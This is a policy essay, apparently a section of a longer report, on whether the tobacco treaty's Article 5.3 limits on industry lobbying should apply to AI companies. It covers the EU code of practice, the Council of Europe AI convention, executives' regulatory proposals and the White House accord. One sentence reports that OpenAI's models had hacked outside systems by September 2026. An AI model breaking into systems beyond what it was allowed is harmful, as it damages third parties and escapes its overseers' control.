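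Disclosure alone may still not be enough, because it works by letting outsiders object to what they see, which takes time and staff. A source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that Big Tech firms have more policy staff than all civil society organisations combined. An organisation with one person on AI policy can read the minutes of a meeting but may not have time to respond before the next draft.

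### A worked example: the EU's code of practice

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. The AI Act places obligations on the companies that provide them, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl from spring 2025, describes how the Commission's AI Office organised the drafting.

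More than 1,000 parties expressed interest, and nearly 400 organisations took part. The AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs of the working groups drafting the code. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half the invitation list.

The other 350 or so organisations had no access to those workshops. Participants said they never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an app where others could upvote questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

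In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Those stakeholders did heavily outnumber developers, but they did not have greater access to the people drafting the code.

The text became weaker between the second and third drafts. Google and Microsoft had argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should not be among the risks that every provider must assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration". That draft also replaced a duty to carry out copyright checks on other parties' datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

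Lobbying is a plausible explanation, but the Commission was also under pressure from the US government and had promised in February 2025 that the code would create no extra burden. The investigation relies on lobbying papers and interviews, some of them anonymous, and the Commission did not reply to questions before publication. The investigation was also published before the final code, so it cannot show whether the chairs later reversed any of these changes.

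If the eight recommendations had applied to AI companies, the one against partnerships and non-binding agreements would have changed the process most. The AI Act provides for this code, so the companies did not offer it as a substitute for law. But a strict reading of the recommendation would still have pushed the Commission towards writing binding rules without them. The companies would then have lost their best bargaining tool, the threat not to sign. Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would refuse to sign unless the text changed significantly, and one civil society participant feared the code would be "a joke" without the providers' signatures.

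The limit on contact would have ended most of the provider workshops or opened them to the public. The AI Office could reasonably have argued that it needed to ask developers how they test their models. But whether discrimination belongs on the mandatory list is a policy question, on which the companies would have submitted written comments like everyone else.

The recommendation on conflicts of interest also covers contractors. The AI Office hired three outside organisations to help run the process and, according to insiders, to review or summarise written comments. One of them, the consultancy Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, the think tank CEPS, had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying corporate members. The Commission had asked bidders whether they had a conflict of interest, but the public management scholar Christoph Demmke told the investigators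 that the Commission has wide discretion and that such ties don't automatically count as a conflict. The tobacco standard would have given it much less discretion.

The other recommendations would have mattered less to the drafting:

- Awareness training might have alerted officials to coordinated lobbying.
- Reporting rules would have revealed what the companies spent on it.
- A ban on preferential treatment would have conflicted with the Commission's wider aim of making Europe one of the "leading AI continents", which is hard to pursue without helping AI firms.
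- The recommendations on charitable activities and state-owned companies would have changed little.

The AI Office could have answered many of the complaints without excluding anyone, for example by publishing the minutes of the provider workshops and meeting civil society groups before the first draft instead of after the third. But it would still have needed the companies' signatures, so it would have had a reason to give their objections extra weight.

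### Who negotiated the Council of Europe's AI treaty

The negotiators of the first binding international treaty on AI took a different approach and kept companies out of the drafting. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. All 46 members negotiated it, along with the EU and observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan, but China, India and Russia did not take part.

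*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry also took part. The companies included Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica. The representatives could attend plenary sessions and comment on drafts, but governments kept all of them out of the group that wrote the text. Officials cited speed and the risk of leaks, not conflicts of interest, as their reasons. The drafting group's documents were confidential, so campaigners could not consult their own members about them.

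Exclusion did not make the treaty strict on companies. The convention covers public authorities and private firms acting on their behalf, but each state chooses whether and how to apply the obligations to other private firms. The United States insisted on this, with support from Britain, Canada and Japan, while the European Commission wanted companies covered by default. Hoxtell attributes the American position to domestic politics and the limits of the president's existing powers.

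Company representatives said little in the negotiations. They realised early that the treaty would suit them, and far fewer of them attended after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023. Civil society groups had more to lose from the closed drafting because they wanted changes that most governments were not already seeking. They still won some of those changes, including a requirement for states to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

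The companies' absence made little difference where governments themselves favoured a position that suited the industry, as with the Philippine delegation at the tobacco talks. Article 5.3 at least tries to deal with this by covering how each government forms its policy at home. The AI convention's Conference of the Parties will set its own rules of procedure after the treaty takes effect. The first states to ratify could use those rules to require delegates and observers to declare their interests, and to admit civil society groups to the kind of discussions that the drafting group held in private.

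## The case for keeping AI companies in the process

Unlike tobacco, AI is a product governments want, and AI companies know much that regulators don't. These differences may weaken the case for copying Article 5.3. Few of the people who make these points discuss the article, so applying their arguments to it is often an inference.

### Whether the conflict is irreconcilable

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. If he is right, a regulator can want AI to be both safer and more widely used, and a company can make money by selling the safer version. The guidelines' principle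 of irreconcilable conflict would then not hold for AI, although Amodei does not draw this conclusion himself.

He has an obvious financial interest in such predictions. But the argument holds even if the predictions are far too optimistic, because it only requires that governments want people to keep using AI, which they clearly do. For example, President Trump launched an AI-powered website for federal services on 29 September 2026, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

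A conflict of interest can still be serious even if it can be reconciled. Amodei himself writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Some proposed policies also aim to limit the product itself, at least temporarily. Amodei wants companies to improve their models more slowly, and a company that obeys such a rule gives up income, much as a cigarette maker does when taxes rise. The comparison with tobacco is therefore closer for limits on AI development than for rules on labelling AI-generated images, for example.

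### What companies know that regulators do not

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the detailed, fast-changing information they would need to write good rules for AI, so agencies turn to experts in the industry they regulate. Dickinson, a law professor, does not see this as a reason to give companies a larger role. He expects firms like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rather rely on general law, such as the law on contracts and compensation for harm, than on new statutes for each technology.

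The gap in knowledge between companies and regulators is widest for models that have not been released. In late November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. A regulator who had studied only released models would not have known about this ability.

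Article 5.3 offers a partial answer, because its guidelines tell governments to require information from companies without giving them a role in drafting policy. A government could likewise require AI developers to provide test results, reports of safety incidents and access to unreleased models. But while a health ministry can easily specify that it wants cigarette production figures, an AI regulator may not know which test would reveal a dangerous ability. Its staff would need to talk to the company's engineers, probably often, so "strictly necessary" contact would cover much more than it does for tobacco.

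Companies may be less useful as a source of published evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US agencies. They removed very short submissions and mass campaigns, which reduced the sample from 13,698 comments to 2,664, and used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law.

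This weakens both the claim that regulators depend on companies for evidence and the fear that companies bury regulators in technical material. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. But they counted citations, which miss the unpublished knowledge that is often a company's most valuable. Earlier research they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, so companies may not need to cite much to be persuasive.

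### Company leaders who ask for regulation

Unlike the cigarette companies, several AI executives have asked governments to regulate them. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for legislation with five elements:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would also have to test the models and submit to independent audits.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's.
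4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human control. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
5. The law would also control the overall pace at which the most advanced models improve.

Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block the training or release of a model, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

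Other companies made similar requests. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new stage. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already published a blueprint for a federal law in June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders.

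David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed expenses that a large company can spread over one family of models, but a small firm with many custom models cannot. In October he had made a similar complaint about a draft safety bill, which he described as "Anthropic-written". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Sacks feared that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, but conceded that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies".

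That concession makes the disagreement narrower than the phrase "regulatory capture" suggests. A higher threshold would address much of the complaint about cost, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. The charge of regulatory capture fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audit costs could protect large firms from competition, but a waiting period between models would also bind Anthropic, and continued liability gives the company no special protection.

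Sacks is not neutral either, since he speaks for an administration that prefers voluntary commitments. US Vice-President JD Vance made the same argument about large companies at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. But others with different politics share their suspicion. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green replied that anyone who takes Vance's argument seriously should also ask whether a few companies ought to dominate AI at all, and should enforce competition law.

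A different criticism is that warnings about AI's future dangers distract from the harm it already does. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, says cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives talk about catastrophe instead. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating rules on documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, some of these executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. Kayser-Bril thinks such warnings made present harms look small and persuaded politicians that only AI's developers could control it.

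The timing fits this account, but Kayser-Bril offers no document showing that executives planned it. Some dangers are no longer hypothetical. By September 2026, OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems, months after executives had reportedly dismissed internal safety warnings. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, which is at least a small sacrifice. But Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first proposed slowing down. A slower race could help a leader keep its position.

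A company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public, so its motives don't settle whether Congress should adopt the rule. They are a reason to have people without the same interest check the details. Refusing every company-drafted bill, as the tobacco guidelines recommend, could mean losing one that is stricter than anything legislators would have written themselves. But Amodei put his proposals in a public essay, where officials can read them without a private meeting. His proposals have not obviously succeeded. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

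### Who counts as the AI industry

The tobacco treaty could define its industry by one kind of product, but the AI industry has no such clear boundary. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how developers use rented cloud computers to train models on data from websites, social media and data brokers. People reach those models through search engines, browsers, app stores and voice assistants. The companies in each of these markets have an interest in AI rules.

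Whether a rule modelled on Article 5.3 covered small AI companies would depend on how it defined the companies it restricted. The leaders of Mistral, Cohere and Synthesia joined those of the largest developers at a lunch with heads of state at the G7 summit in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Altman told the meeting that society as a whole should shape AI's future, "not just … the companies building the most capable systems". The lunch was held in private, so the public learned little about what the companies had asked for.

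Many governments also have an interest in AI because they use it and see it as a source of national power, even where they own no AI company. Following the tobacco guidelines' advice on state-owned companies would not remove that interest.

A law could handle part of this problem by regulating contacts with officials instead of particular companies. Officials would record and limit any private meeting about AI rules, whether the visitor came from a chipmaker, a cloud provider or a start-up. The strictest limits could apply only to developers above a certain size and the groups they fund, though officials would still have to identify those groups. Campaigners have not proposed this adaptation of the tobacco rule.

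### Rights to petition the government

In the United States, the First Amendment protects the right of companies as well as individuals to petition the government, so a law that banned AI companies from lobbying would be very hard to defend. The Administrative Procedure Act also requires federal agencies to invite comments on most proposed rules and consider the ones they receive. Tran and colleagues note that anyone can submit comments, so an agency could not simply discard one because it came from OpenAI.

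But the right to speak does not entitle companies to a meeting with officials. In Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight (1984), the Supreme Court held that members of the public have no general constitutional right to make policymakers listen to them. This leaves room for a rule like Article 5.3, whose guidelines mostly govern what officials do and do not forbid companies to speak. An agency could decline private meetings with companies and keep their staff off its drafting team, but still read the companies' written comments. Companies might challenge a rule that applied to their industry alone, so a general rule on private contact would be safer.

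Established practice can be as much of an obstacle as law. Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022) found in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* that Article 5.3 clashes with the partnerships that many governments favour in other policy areas and with the belief that good government means consulting stakeholders. Officials who find it difficult to turn away tobacco companies would probably find it harder to turn away AI companies, whose help they want.

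### Attempts to extend the rule to other industries

Public health researchers have recommended Article 5.3 as a model for dealing with the alcohol and food industries, and others have recommended it for fossil fuels and agribusiness. Ralston, Bialous and Collin caution that using it as a model can give the impression that tobacco control has already solved the problem. In 2022 they described the FCTC as the only treaty of its kind that explicitly tries to manage the risks posed by a particular industry.

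Alcohol is probably the closest comparison to tobacco, since it too is an addictive product that kills millions of people. In February 2020, WHO's Executive Board considered developing a binding treaty on alcohol but left it out of the final decision, choosing instead an action plan for 2022–2030 and a review in 2030 (Zhou, 2020, *European Journal of Risk Regulation*). Zhou suggests that governments could put guidance on conflicts of interest into non-binding agreements instead of waiting for a treaty. She also warns that a treaty without protections against these conflicts could leave that gap in place for a long time. Drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice.

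The UN climate treaty has no equivalent of Article 5.3 either, as the campaigner Rachel Rose Jackson complains in Efficacy News' *Experts Call for Big Tobacco and Big Polluters to Be Barred*. Jackson belongs to a coalition of more than 450 organisations that wants to keep polluters from interfering in climate talks. It has won a disclosure requirement, first applied at the late-2025 talks, that participants from outside government reveal who funds them and confirm that they support the treaty's aims. An oil company that did both could still attend.

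By contrast, the organisers of the UN biodiversity treaty's October 2026 summit in Armenia removed company names from the list of 9,300 delegates. Sherrington, Carlile and Wear could identify people from Shell, Bayer, Rio Tinto and other companies only by comparing the names with earlier lists (*UN Fails to Disclose Company Names on Biodiversity Summit Delegates List*, 2026). The official count was nearly 480 business delegates, about 5% of the total and 60% fewer than at the previous summit. They included 128 from finance and 19 from oil and gas. The oil and gas group was larger than the delegations of Malaysia, Guyana and Haiti combined.

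These cases suggest that excluding AI companies by treaty would be very difficult, because campaigners have not achieved this even for industries whose products cause well-documented harm. Requiring disclosure is more realistic, but the biodiversity summit shows how easily organisers can withdraw such a requirement, which is a reason to write it into a treaty's rules.

### Designs between exclusion and open access

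Publishing records of meetings is the simplest of the intermediate measures. A useful record would name everyone present, summarise what the company asked for and appear while officials could still change the draft, since minutes released after a vote help only historians and journalists. Publication would also let smaller companies see whether a larger rival was asking for rules that suited it, the danger Sacks describes.

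People who advise governments would declare their interests, as would company staff. An academic might declare research grants or free computing time from an AI company, or shares in one. Officials could then decide whether the person should draft rules, give evidence or withdraw.

Waiting periods would stop regulators from moving straight into company jobs, or company staff from immediately regulating their former employers. A compulsory wait would go further than the tobacco guidelines, which ask officials only to report such plans. It could discourage engineers from joining the government, because few employers outside the AI companies need the same skills. A government could limit this effect by banning former officials from lobbying for a year or two while leaving them free to do technical work.

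The fourth measure would separate technical evidence from drafting, and it is the best answer to the argument about expertise. It might work as follows:

1. The regulator publishes its technical questions, and companies answer in writing, with penalties for false information.
2. Independent evaluators check the answers by testing the models themselves.
3. Technical staff meet company engineers where something remains unclear, and publish a summary that leaves out trade secrets and dangerous details.
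4. A different team, which has not met the companies, drafts the rule.
5. Everyone comments on the draft at the same time.

The evaluators that Amodei wants inside companies could carry out the second step. Their pay and future access would need to be independent of the company, or they might hesitate to report bad news. The separation would still be imperfect, because technical findings affect policy. If a company persuades the evaluators that a test is meaningless, the drafters will probably not require it.

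### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The one-page document is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future "laws or regulations".

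Under the tobacco guidelines, governments would refuse a voluntary agreement like this, because it can make a law seem unnecessary while leaving companies free to ignore their promises. Governments would also avoid a ceremony like this one, at which the president sat at a table with company leaders and praised their "tremendous self-policing". The guidelines do not cover AI, so the White House broke no rule, but the reason for refusing such agreements is still relevant.

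The signatories and officials disagreed about whether the accord was a substitute for law. Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei called it only "a start", and later wrote that it had encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt steps like Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. On this view, the accord was useful because companies could begin outside audits at once, while Congress might take years to require them.

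VandeHei and Allen reported no new federal laws as of 2 December. This fits the fear that voluntary promises delay legislation, but Congress might not have acted in those two months anyway. The accord at least did not stop Amodei from asking for binding rules in November. The White House could have kept the early audits and avoided some of the risk by disclosing its meetings with the six companies, publishing the drafts they commented on, and setting a date for Congress to consider binding rules.
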